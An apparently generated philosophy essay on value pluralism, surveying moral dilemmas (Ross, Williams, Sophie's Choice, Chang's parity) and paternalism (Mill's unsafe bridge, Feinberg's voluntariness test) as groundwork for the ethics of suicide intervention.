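# Respecting autonomy and preventing harm: value pluralism and the case of suicide intervention

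## What it means for values to conflict

Two values conflict when acting on one means acting against the other. Respecting a person's choices and protecting that person from harm usually require the same behaviour, but sometimes they require opposite acts, most painfully when one person steps in to stop another's suicide. Philosophers disagree about how to decide such cases and about whether even the right decision wrongs someone. They developed much of the vocabulary for discussing these conflicts by studying less serious cases.

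In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates draws from Cephalus, an elderly merchant, the definition that justice is speaking the truth and paying one's debts. He tests it by supposing that a friend leaves weapons in a man's keeping while in his right mind, and asks for them back when he is not. Cephalus agrees that nobody ought to return them. Sean McAleer explains in a commentary on LibreTexts that Cephalus should therefore give up the definition, because it implies that returning the weapons would be just and he thinks it would not be.

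Plato's Socrates says that weapons left with a man are still a debt, even when their owner threatens others and the man must on no account return them. The duties to repay what one owes and to prevent harm both apply, but preventing harm clearly prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds that the case feels easy partly because the man can return the weapons later, once their owner no longer threatens anyone.

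Other conflicts may be moral dilemmas, a term philosophers reserve for situations in which a person is required to do each of two acts but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between fighting the Germans and staying with his mother, is a standard candidate. Philosophers dispute whether any real case fits the definition. Being unable to decide between two duties does not prove that neither overrides the other, since a person can fail to see which one does.

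### Autonomy and harm

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values. The word covers the ability to do this, the exercise of that ability, and a claim on other people. Suppose a surgeon warns a seventy-year-old woman who loves skiing that another season may ruin her knee. She has the ability because she can understand the warning, weigh it against what skiing means to her, and decide. She exercises it when she thinks the matter through and books the trip. She also has a claim on her family that they leave the decision to her.

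A person can have the ability to run her own life, exercise that ability, or have a claim to have her decisions respected, without having all three at once. Someone who always goes along with what her husband prefers may have the ability and hardly use it. A patient under anaesthetic temporarily can't exercise it, but she keeps a claim that the surgeons stick to the operation she agreed to. A person in a crisis may keep the general ability but lack it for one particular decision, and two observers who agree about that can still disagree about how it affects her claim. In many arguments about autonomy, people are therefore talking about different things.

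Harm here means a setback to a person's interests, the things in which that person has a stake. It differs from pain, since a dentist's drill hurts but usually serves the patient's interests. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg adds that bad luck or natural events can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. An earthquake harms people in the ordinary sense, but harm in the usual legal sense requires a human agent, who Feinberg says can be the person harmed.

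A choice can be autonomous and harmful at once. If the skier's knee gives out, she has set back her interest in walking without pain, even though the choice was her own, informed and considered. Autonomy concerns whose choice it was and how she came to make it, while harm concerns what the choice does to her. People quite often say of their own past that they knew what they were doing and that it was bad for them. Defining a person's interests as whatever she autonomously chooses would remove the conflict, but it would also make such informed mistakes impossible. Feinberg takes a person's good to consist in the harmonious advancement of all her interests. A ruined knee harms one of them, but whether skiing harms her on balance depends on how much of her life skiing supports.

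### Paternalism and the capacity to decide

Paternalism is interfering with a person without their consent for their own good. Keeping the weapons from Plato's friend is paternalistic if the aim is to protect the friend, but not if it is to protect others.

Soft paternalism is interfering only where the choice is, or may be, uninformed, impaired or otherwise not the person's own. For example, a friend takes a drunk man's phone to stop him from emailing his resignation, and gives it back the next morning. Hard paternalism is interfering for a person's good even though the choice is informed and voluntary, as when the skier's son hides his mother's skis despite knowing that she fully understood the surgeon.

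Most people find the friend easier to defend, because he protects the man from a decision the man may not recognise as his own in the morning. But the words "or may be" in the definition also cover interference based only on a suspicion of impairment. This will sometimes stop a person who was thinking clearly, and that person has the same complaint as the skier.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. A man with early dementia may follow his dentist's explanation, remember it long enough to compare the toothache with the loss of the tooth, and say that he wants to keep the tooth. He has the capacity for that decision, but he may lack it for the sale of his house if he cannot keep the terms in mind. Capacity does not guarantee an autonomous choice, since someone who has it may still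 be acting under threat or on false information.

The definition also does not depend on whether the choice is wise. If a bad choice were enough to prove incapacity, an observer could call any choice they disliked impaired, and hard paternalism would be mistaken for soft paternalism.

### Duties that count and can give way

Plato's debt is still owed, even though it is right not to repay it. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) developed a general theory of such duties in *The Right and the Good* and called them prima facie duties. As he admitted, the label misleads because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first glance. Many philosophers now use the term pro tanto duty for a duty that always counts but that other duties can outweigh.

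Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and comes upon an accident whose victims need help. Ross thinks helping is plainly right, but that the promise still counts. The person who breaks it feels "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and ought to make it up to the friend somehow. Ross compares the duty to a physical force. Gravity acts on a body even when other forces determine where it goes, and similarly, the fact that an act breaks a promise counts against it even when the act is right. What a person actually ought to do depends on everything that counts for and against the act, taken together.

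His first list has seven such duties. He then argues that justice (matching happiness to merit) and self-improvement are both ways of producing good, and folds them into beneficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) accordingly counts five:

- fidelity, or keeping promises;
- reparation for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude for benefits received;
- beneficence, or producing as much good as possible;
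- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

Respect for autonomy is not on Ross's list of basic duties, but he offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality for it", so its absence doesn't rule it out as a basic duty. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, explains how one would argue for an addition. Some familiar duties derive from more basic ones. Ross, for example, derives the duty not to lie from non-maleficence and an implied promise to tell the truth, so lying is arguably not wrong in the card game Cheat, where the players have agreed to it and nobody gets hurt. A new duty is basic only if it cannot be derived from the existing five in this way.

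Respect for autonomy seems a fair candidate for addition to Ross's list of duties. Suppose hiding the skis saves the woman's knee, breaks no promise, and leaves her happier over the years than she would otherwise have been. Beneficence favours hiding them, and any remaining objection is hard to find on Ross's list. A defender of the list could reply that overruling her is itself an injury, so the case falls under non-maleficence. But that reply probably stretches "injury" until it means the same as disrespect, and then the two sides disagree only about what to call the duty.

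### One value or several

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which cannot be reduced to one. Value monism is the view that all value is ultimately of one kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Elinor Mason warns against confusing pluralism with relativism, since a pluralist does not hold that all systems of values are equally true. She also points out that almost everyone accepts that many different things have value. Pluralists and monists disagree about whether the value of these things comes from one basic value or several. A monist who thinks that only well-being matters in the end can care a great deal about autonomy, believing that people mostly do better when they run their own lives. For that monist, the skier and her son disagree about how to achieve the most well-being.

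Pluralists cite regret as evidence for their view. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can reasonably regret what she gave up even when she chose correctly, and that this would be odd if the better option just offered more of the same good. Thomas Hurka replied on the monists' behalf with the example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Giving the ten is better, but the first person gets nothing, which is a real loss. Mason grants that this explains regret but doubts that it explains moral regret, because on the monist's own view what matters morally is the pleasure, not whose it is. The compunction that Ross describes is closer to what pluralists have in mind, since it comes with something owed to a particular person, but it does not refute monism. A monist can say that people who feel compunction after breaking promises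 are more reliable, and that the feeling is useful for that reason.

### Reducing, ranking and judging

Pluralists and monists settle conflicts between values differently. The monist's procedure is the simplest, which is to translate both values into one and choose the larger amount. Ross mainly criticized G. E. Moore's version, on which the right act is whichever produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, to whom nobody has promised anything. Moore's theory seems to require breaking the promise. Ross thinks only a much larger gap could justify breaking it.

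Moore's side can reply that the count is incomplete, since keeping a promise strengthens trust, which adds x, and breaking it weakens trust, which subtracts y. Keeping the promise is then worth 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y, so keeping it is better. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z. After the loss of trust is subtracted, breaking the promise is worth 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping it. However small z is, the theory again requires breaking the promise. Similarly, if respecting choices matters only for the good it does, any extra benefit that remains after counting every side effect is enough to justify hiding the skis.

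Ross's argument here is less decisive than it looks. In 1932, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge challenged him with cases such as a promise to restring a violin by four o'clock, where the owner falls ill before then and can never play again. Hardly anyone thinks the promise still binds, and a theory that counts only the good produced can easily explain why. Ross had to say that both parties had assumed an unspoken condition.

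A pluralist can instead keep the values separate and rank them, so that the higher one always prevails. John Rawls ordered his two principles of justice this way, an arrangement known as lexical priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for ranking moral rules in general. First, neither preventing harm nor keeping promises can plausibly always take priority over the other, since harms and promises both vary in importance. Second, a ranking doesn't help when a single rule requires two incompatible acts, as when two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one.

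That leaves judging case by case, which is Ross's answer. He could find "no general rules" for estimating how stringent the duties are, and he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." He compared the verdict to judging the beauty of a poem as a whole, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and defects. Rawls objected that a theory without any account of how to weigh its principles is "half a conception". This is a serious objection, particularly when a stranger, a doctor or a judge has to justify a decision to the person they overruled. Ross argued that his opponents are no better off, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also relies on an opinion about which is the greater good.

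However, Ross held that the duty not to injure people is in general more binding than the duty to do them good, and that keeping promises normally comes before benevolence. McNaughton shows that much of this can be explained without ranking the duties. If two acts would do equal good and one also keeps a promise, the promise decides between them simply because it is an additional consideration. On a stronger reading, a duty is inherently weightier if no amount of good could outweigh its gravest instances. McNaughton finds this implausible for the duty to keep promises but more plausible for the duty not to kill an innocent child. Robinson (2010), in *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?*, defends a different reading of Ross and suggests in passing that a promise may count as trivial compared with some good when a reasonable promisee would condone breaking it.

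"Autonomy comes first" can be read in the same range of ways. As a strict ranking, it means that no amount of harm to the skier could justify her son in interfering. As a claim about starting weight, it means that he would need a very strong reason, and someone then has to say how strong. A soft paternalist may feel no tension, because she interferes only when she doubts that the choice is the person's own, so she can deny overriding autonomy. But if the choice is informed, voluntary and gravely harmful, and she still wants to step in, she has to say whether autonomy can come first and still give way.

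## Agamemnon and Sartre's student: can every choice be wrong?

In Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, bad weather traps the Greek fleet at Aulis on its way to Troy. A prophet reveals that the goddess Artemis sent the weather, and that the fleet can sail only if its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He owes it to his men to go on and to his daughter not to kill her. He asks how he could become a deserter, then sacrifices her. After the war, his wife Clytemnestra murders him in revenge.

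A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had a brother who was killed in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces, but he lived with his mother and was her one consolation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, staying would certainly help one person, while leaving might contribute a little, or nothing, to defeating an unjust aggressor.

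Many readers feel that both men will have something to answer for whatever they do. Both may be in moral dilemmas, but it may also be that one of the two acts is right and still wrongs somebody. People easily confuse these claims. Someone who overrules another person to protect them could be right to do so, face no dilemma, and still have wronged that person.

### Williams's argument from regret

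The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). His 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency" starts from what people feel after a moral conflict. Someone who cannot fulfil two duties and acts for the best still regrets the duty they left undone.

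Williams knew that this regret might be only distress. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, quotes him distinguishing the regret of a man who had to do something appalling from the regret of a man who thinks he did something he ought not to have done. His argument requires the second kind of regret, and that regret must be fitting. This is plausible for Agamemnon. Most people would think worse of him if, after killing his daughter, he felt he had nothing to reproach himself for.

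If deciding for the expedition had cancelled Agamemnon's duty to Iphigenia, he would have had nothing to regret. Williams complained that philosophers who deny real moral conflict "eliminate from the scene the 'ought' that is not acted upon". He concluded that this "ought" still applied.

Conflicts between beliefs differ from ethical conflicts. A traveller who thinks the train leaves at five, and then learns that it leaves at six, drops the earlier belief entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in a companion paper that a rational person must think conflicts of belief can eventually be eliminated, but need not think the same of ethical conflicts.

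Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what someone still owes or rightly regrets after making the best choice they could in a moral conflict. The compunction Ross describes is an example. But Ross held that only the winning duty is a duty in the full sense, while Williams held that the losing duty is just as real.

The argument does not show that Agamemnon was in a moral dilemma. Williams read the play as the story of a man who found that he had to choose the sacrifice. He rejected Martha Nussbaum's reading, in which Agamemnon could not escape having to choose between two terrible acts. In later work, Williams called the regret people feel about their own past actions "agent-regret". In these conflicts, people who feel it wish that things had been otherwise, but they do not necessarily wish they had acted otherwise. Agamemnon could therefore believe both that he did what he had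 to do and that he wronged his daughter.

Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, accepts much of this but objects that Williams never explains when a defeated reason still binds. Sometimes it clearly doesn't. Someone who lies to a killer at the door, because nothing else will help prevent a murder, has no reason to regret the lie. But when it is right to lie to someone who deserves the truth, some guilt is appropriate. Similarly, when Ross's promiser helps at the accident, the friend left waiting has not released them from the promise. Fives concludes that a stronger reason can defeat a duty without cancelling it. His examples suggest a rule he does not state, that the duty survives when the person to whom it was owed still has a claim, as Iphigenia did, since she had done nothing to lose it.

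Williams distinguished thin concepts such as obligation from thick ones such as cowardice and gratitude, which describe an act as well as judging it. Fives also thinks Williams assumed without argument that a thick concept would always settle what to do in the end, as the thought of desertion did for Agamemnon. A thin obligation not to harm one's child might have decided the matter instead. Fives adds that if thin obligations could never prevail, there would be little to regret in failing to meet one. Williams's larger theory is therefore hard to reconcile with his point about regret, which is probably the better of the two.

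### The argument from "ought" implies "can"

Opponents of dilemmas have an argument that does not depend on anyone's feelings. Applied to Agamemnon, it goes like this:

1. Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition.
2. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If a person ought to do something, that person can do it ("ought" implies "can").
5. If a person ought to do A and ought to do B, that person ought to do A and B together (the agglomeration principle).
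6. So Agamemnon ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 5).
7. So he can do both (from 4 and 6), which contradicts 3.

The first three lines only describe the supposed dilemma, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up either "ought" implies "can" or agglomeration. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought" implies "can", while Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep both principles and deny that the first two lines can both be true when the third is. Conee called the idea that two absolute obligations might conflict "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible".

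Williams's reason for his choice was that Agamemnon can either lead the expedition or spare his daughter, so each duty taken singly passes the test that "ought" implies "can". Only a combined duty to do both fails it. Similarly, a family may be able to afford a new car or a holiday, but not both.

But people rely on agglomeration all the time. Shyam Nair gives the example of Smith, who ought by law either to fight in the army or to do alternative service. As a religious pacifist, he also ought not to fight. It obviously follows that Smith ought to do alternative service, and the natural way to derive this is to combine his two duties. As Matchett explains, the logician Mathieu Beirlaen proposed a compromise that lets duties combine unless it is impossible to fulfil both. This allows the inference about Smith but not the one about Agamemnon. An opponent will say that the exception is there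 only to make room for dilemmas, although it does fit how people ordinarily reason.

Giving up only the principle that "ought" implies "can" leads to a stranger result. By agglomeration, Agamemnon ought to do both of two things that he cannot do together. In standard logic, an impossibility entails everything. So if people also ought to do whatever their duties entail, Agamemnon ought to do everything, even things unrelated to his dilemma, such as learning the flute. Nair calls this an explosion of obligations.

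Another argument against dilemmas does not rely on agglomeration. Leading the expedition makes killing Iphigenia unavoidable. If people ought to do whatever their duties make unavoidable, and Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition, then he ought to kill her. But he also ought not to kill her, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. Most philosophers on either side think no act can be both, and Lemmon himself conceded that a logic of obligation without this principle contains only truisms and paradoxes.

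Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that an obligation to do something does not make everything that act entails obligatory. They can cite the Good Samaritan paradox. Someone ought to help the victim of a robbery, and helping the victim entails that a robbery took place, but it hardly follows that the robbery ought to have taken place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless judges the principles in this argument harder to deny than those in the better-known one. It also notes that a defender who rejects a principle only because it rules out dilemmas has reached only a standoff.

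The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) answered a broader worry, that a morality which produces dilemmas must contradict itself. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer ought to keep a client's confidences and be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. These duties conflict when a client lies under oath, but they are consistent because a lawyer could always obey both in a world where clients never did so. The rules that people should respect each other's choices and protect each other from harm are consistent by the same test, because they would never conflict in a world where nobody chose anything harmful.

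Marcus's definition answers the charge of contradiction, but it is little help to the lawyer, who has to decide what to do in a world where clients commit perjury.

### Guilt, amends and ignorance

Terrance McConnell argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) that the usual reasons for believing in dilemmas are not good enough. He criticized, among other things, the inference from regret to wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield, without enough anaesthetic, will intensely regret the pain she causes. She has done nothing wrong and does not think she has. Guilt differs from regret because it includes the belief that one has done wrong. So a philosopher who insists that Sartre's student should feel guilty, and not just regretful, whatever he does has assumed that the student is in a dilemma instead of showing it.

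Nair answers that this works only if the belief in having done wrong is what separates guilt from regret. If the two differ in some other way, one could recognize the student's guilt first and then ask what it is evidence of. However, even real guilt may be poor evidence of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a child on a sled whom he could not have seen. Bill did nothing wrong, but he feels guilty, and most people would find it chilling if he calmly explained that he owed the parents no apology.

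Like guilt, making amends doesn't prove that someone did wrong. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda may still encourage Belinda out of ordinary decency. Both sides can therefore accept that people feel guilt or make amends after a conflict, but they disagree about whether this is because they did something wrong.

The medic may not be the best comparison for Agamemnon. She causes pain to the same soldier whose life she saves, whereas Agamemnon sacrifices Iphigenia for the sake of other people. Someone who interferes with another person for that person's own good seems more like the medic in this respect. But the comparison fails if the soldier was thinking clearly and refused the operation.

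Another reply is that these cases are hard only because the person doesn't know enough. Perhaps the student ought to go if he would make a real difference to the war and stay if he would make none, and he feels torn because he does not know which is true. This is probably the right account of many agonizing decisions, and it explains why people facing them look for information as well as courage. But it cannot cover every case. Marcus considered someone who has made two equally important promises and can keep only one. That person may know everything relevant and still find that neither promise outweighs the other.

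### When one principle conflicts with itself

The hardest case of this kind comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same reason to save each child, and it is equally strong for both.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such cases symmetrical. They are difficult for philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist, because they usually try to show that one principle overrides the other. Sophie's case involves only one principle, that a mother ought to save her child, and it makes no sense for a principle to override itself. More information would not help Sophie either.

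Opponents reply that Sophie has a disjunctive duty to save one child or the other, which she fulfills by saving either. Similarly, a donor who can afford a meaningful gift to only one of several good charities ought to give to one of them, and hardly anyone thinks the donor wrongs the rest. Some philosophers find this reply less convincing when every option is forbidden than when several are obligatory. By naming one child, Sophie takes part in handing over the other, whereas the donor does nothing to the charities that get no money.

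Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defends the disjunctive reply on moral grounds. He starts from the gut reaction that anyone who says Sophie did wrong whatever she chose "miscasts a victim as a wrong-doer". People could justly complain about a god who gave them commandments they could not keep all of and then condemned them for failing. They could also justly complain about a legal system under which every possible act was a crime. Sayre-McCord thinks a morality containing dilemmas would be unfair in the same way.

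For any moral theory that produces dilemmas, he constructs a "fairer counterpart" that keeps all the original's principles and values but adds one exception. Where the original implies that a person ought to do A and ought to do B, but the person cannot do both, the counterpart implies only that the person ought to do A or B. Most believers in dilemmas agree that it is unfair to demand the impossible, which is part of why they find such situations tragic. So by their own standards, the counterpart is better in one respect. If it is no worse in any other, they have reason to prefer this dilemma-free theory to the original.

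Sayre-McCord's favourite objection to his own argument is that it confuses a better theory of morality with a theory of a better morality. If two friends worked out what the law of their country is and then agreed on fairer laws, their agreement would give them no reason to revise their description of the law. He accepts this about law but denies it about morality. If the friends had listed the principles of morality and then found a morally better set, they would have reason to doubt that the first list was correct, because asking what morality requires is partly asking which principles deserve people's allegiance.

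This is a strong reply, but Sayre-McCord admits that it has limits. It does not work against someone whose most basic principles directly entail conflicting duties, because adding the exception would abandon the core of that person's view. He is also torn about whether a set of principles can be unfair when no person or institution imposes it. But he rejects the charge that a disjunctive duty would let Sophie toss a coin, because the counterpart keeps every other moral consideration, including any duty to face such a choice with the seriousness it deserves.

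He uses "wrong" for acts that warrant blame or guilt, and he allows that someone who did nothing wrong in this sense may still owe an apology or compensation. His argument therefore gives a good reason not to condemn Sophie, but it is consistent with most of what Williams said about remainders.

### Several sources of value and one measure

The philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that values themselves conflict. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, summarizes his view as holding that people cannot fully realize all the fundamental values together. Justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy would mean forgiving him. A woman who learns that her husband has been unfaithful gains knowledge and may lose her happiness. Berlin concluded that people who follow a political ideology built around a single value will sacrifice the others to achieve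 it.

Such clashes do not by themselves establish value pluralism. A person who cared only about pleasure could still have to choose between a concert and a dinner on the same evening. To show that there are several basic values, one has to show that what is lost by choosing one option differs in kind from what is gained.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Fragmentation of Value* (1979) that moral dilemmas could arise from conflicts between different kinds of value. As *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* (Rajczi, 2002) presents his argument, moral value has several sources, including utility, justice and ideals of human excellence, and none of them reduces to another. People cannot always compare values from different sources, so some conflicts may have no resolution. In one of Nagel's cases, a bomb will destroy a city unless someone tortures a terrorist.

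The monist answers that there is a common measure. John Stuart Mill thought there had to be one, because one basic principle might approve an act that another condemned, and people would then need a more general principle as "umpire between them". But needing an umpire does not prove that one exists. Donald Regan defended the common measure without relying on that need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), he held that of any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value, and that people who cannot tell which have simply not worked it out.

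Pluralists object that a common measure would distort what people care about. If the same unit measured the value of a child and a holiday, a parent could work out how many holidays the child was worth. Losing the child would then differ from missing a holiday only in degree, which is not how parents see it. A monist can reply that parents do better by their children if they never make such calculations. That explains the attitude quite well, but it also implies that parents are mistaken about what they are responding to.

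Even if the pluralist is right, the values may still be comparable. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they share no unit, and people can often rank such values easily. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life.

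### The small-improvement argument

To show that two options are incomparable, one has to show that neither is better and that they are not equally good. The best-known argument for this uses a small improvement to one of them. Ruth Chang illustrates it in *Hard Choices* with an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, asking only which tastes better to the person eating them at that moment.

Suppose the person tries both and finds neither better, since the pie is warm and comforting and the sorbet tart and refreshing. To test whether they are equally good, someone adds whipped cream to the pie, and the person agrees that this improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But the person compares the improved pie with the sorbet and still finds neither better. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, and on the usual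 definition they are incomparable.

Joseph Raz used the same reasoning about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice. Someone like Regan would say that one career is better and the chooser cannot see which. That is harder to say about the desserts, because people are normally the authority on what tastes better to them. If the person cannot be sure that the cream makes a difference, one can add more.

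John Broome raises a more serious objection, that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Between the pies that are clearly better than the sorbet and those that are clearly worse, there may be a range where it is neither true nor false that the pie is better. Chang answers that if the comparison were merely indeterminate, a person could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, and hard choices would no longer be hard. Her answer is more persuasive for careers than for desserts, because most people would happily choose a dessert arbitrarily.

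Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between the desserts, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, being on a par. Two things are on a par when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang's main argument, applied to the desserts, starts with a row of pies. Each is very slightly worse than the one before, and the last is so bad that it is clearly worse than the sorbet, which makes the two comparable. Chang holds that a tiny difference in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so the second-to-last pie must also be comparable with the sorbet, and so must every pie back to the first. Since the first pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good, it must be related to it in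 some fourth way.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument is uncomfortably close to the ancient puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so that a single grain turns out to be a heap too. Parity remains controversial, but if Elson is right, the objection weakens only the case for parity as a fourth relation. The whipped cream example still shows that "neither is better" need not mean "they are equally good".

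If some options are on a par, that would affect who should choose between them. Chang thinks that when the reasons a person finds in the world don't settle a choice, the person can create a further reason by committing to one option. If another season of skiing and a sound knee are on a par for the skier, her son has not found a better option that she is missing. And if a commitment settles the matter, it presumably has to be hers.

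### From incomparable options to dilemmas

Incomparable options do not by themselves create a moral dilemma either. Nobody is obliged to eat the pie or the sorbet, so a person who picks one has failed at nothing. Duties can work the same way. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If the second is enough to justify a choice, a person facing two incomparable duties may fulfil either. Believers in dilemmas need the further premise that each duty still requires its own act even though neither outranks the other.

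Rajczi argues that they can get this premise from absolute prohibitions. If deciding whether to torture Nagel's terrorist were a matter of weighing reasons, either one side would outweigh the other or both options would be permissible. If torture were absolutely prohibited but letting people die were not, the answer would be to let the bomb go off. Only someone who thinks that both are absolutely prohibited faces a dilemma. Rajczi finds that most people are reluctant to absolutely prohibit allowing something to happen, but he knows of no good argument that such a prohibition is impossible. Similarly, someone who held that nobody may ever overrule an informed choice, and that nobody may ever stand by while another person comes to grave harm, would have to accept that there are dilemmas. Allowing exceptions to either rule would be enough to avoid this conclusion.

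Dilemmas also don't depend on there being more than one value. If Sophie is in a dilemma, the value of her children's lives is enough to create it. A theory whose only rule was to keep every promise would produce dilemmas for anyone who had made two incompatible promises. Sayre-McCord makes the same point about a theory whose only duty is to respect everyone, since respecting one person might require something incompatible with respecting another. So a person who made respect for autonomy the only value, or ranked it above all others, would still face conflicts. Two people can make choices that cannot both be respected, and a person can make a choice that leaves them unable to choose later.

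## Mill's unsafe bridge and slavery contract

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may force an adult to do something merely for that adult's own good. Yet he would let a stranger seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge, and he denied that anyone could make a binding agreement to become a slave, which would mean giving up all later choices. Both cases look like exceptions to his principle, and philosophers have since used them in arguing about when respect for autonomy allows people to stop a suicide.

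### The harm principle

Mill's harm principle allows society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. In *Paternalism* (1972), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin found at least two principles in it: that preventing harm to others is sometimes enough to justify compulsion, and that a person's own good never is.

Harm to others justifies compulsion only sometimes. *On Liberty* gives the example of a competitive examination, whose winners gain from other people's disappointment but owe them nothing. The ban on compelling people for their own good always holds, although it does not cover children. People may still advise, argue with, or even avoid someone whose conduct they dislike. The skier's son, for example, may plead with his mother but not hide her skis.

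Mill was a utilitarian, so he defended this ban by the good it does. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, finds two main arguments in Mill's defence. Adults usually know their own interests better than any outsider does, and they develop their judgement by using it. These arguments strongly support leaving people alone as a rule, but Feinberg points out that they cannot support a ban without exceptions. Mill showed that overruling a person always does that person some harm, but not that this harm is always greater than the harm prevented.

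Feinberg prefers to treat autonomy as a right that takes strict priority and does not depend on the good it does. He calls it personal sovereignty, by analogy with the sovereignty of nations. Just as a country may not invade a neighbour to improve the lives of the people there, nobody may overrule an adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good.

### The walker who does not know

Mill supposes that an official, or anyone else, sees a man starting across a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill says that person may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

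This is a surprising claim, since the man did want to cross and the official grabbed him to prevent it. It is plausible only because his desire to cross depended on the false belief that the bridge would hold. The argument would be much worse if it appealed to whatever the man wants most in general. A smoker presumably wants to be healthy, but someone who confiscates her cigarettes still frustrates a choice she made knowing the facts.

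Mill allows only a warning when harm is possible but not certain, because only the person taking the risk "can judge of the sufficiency of the motive" for taking it. Suppose the bridge will probably hold and a doctor wants to cross it to reach a patient. An engineer can tell her the odds, but not how much danger the visit is worth to her. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly, for whom a warning may be no use.

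In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill, the philosopher C. L. Ten adds that the official does not need the man's approval afterwards. If the man knew the bridge was unsafe and objects to being stopped, the official was still right to seize him, because the official had no way of knowing that the man knew. But it would be wrong to seize him again.

### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

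In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg developed the bridge case into a general test for when the state may stop a person from harming himself. On this test, it may do so only if his choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for a short time to find out whether it is. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and misinformation, drink, strong excitement and immature reasoning all reduce it. Feinberg thinks a nonvoluntary choice is as alien to the person who makes it as somebody else's choice.

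He applies the test to a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, he has not chosen to take a harmful drug, and the state may back the doctor's refusal. But if he knows that the drug carries a long-term risk like that of cigarettes and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state may keep reminding him of the risk, and perhaps tax the drug, but may not forbid it.

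Feinberg lets bystanders presume that a choice is not voluntary if it is harmful and unusual enough. They may restrain the person until an official body has investigated, and the stronger the presumption, the stricter the standard of evidence should be. The officials must establish whether the choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise. Feinberg holds that people should always presume a wish to die by suicide is nonvoluntary, and also harmful to others, until someone shows otherwise, which he thinks is sometimes possible.

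In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg required only that a choice be "voluntary enough". Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that how voluntary a choice must be depends on how grave and irreversible the harm would be. A man who has not slept can decide to skip dinner, but perhaps he should not sell his house that day. This standard is sensible but easy to abuse. Arneson notes that Feinberg knew that setting it too high would leave little difference between soft and hard paternalism.

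### The walker who knows

Suppose a photographer has read the engineer's report on the bridge and still wants to cross it for a picture. Under Feinberg's test, the official can hold her long enough to confirm that she has read the report and is calm and sober. He then has to let her go, even if he thinks no picture is worth the risk.

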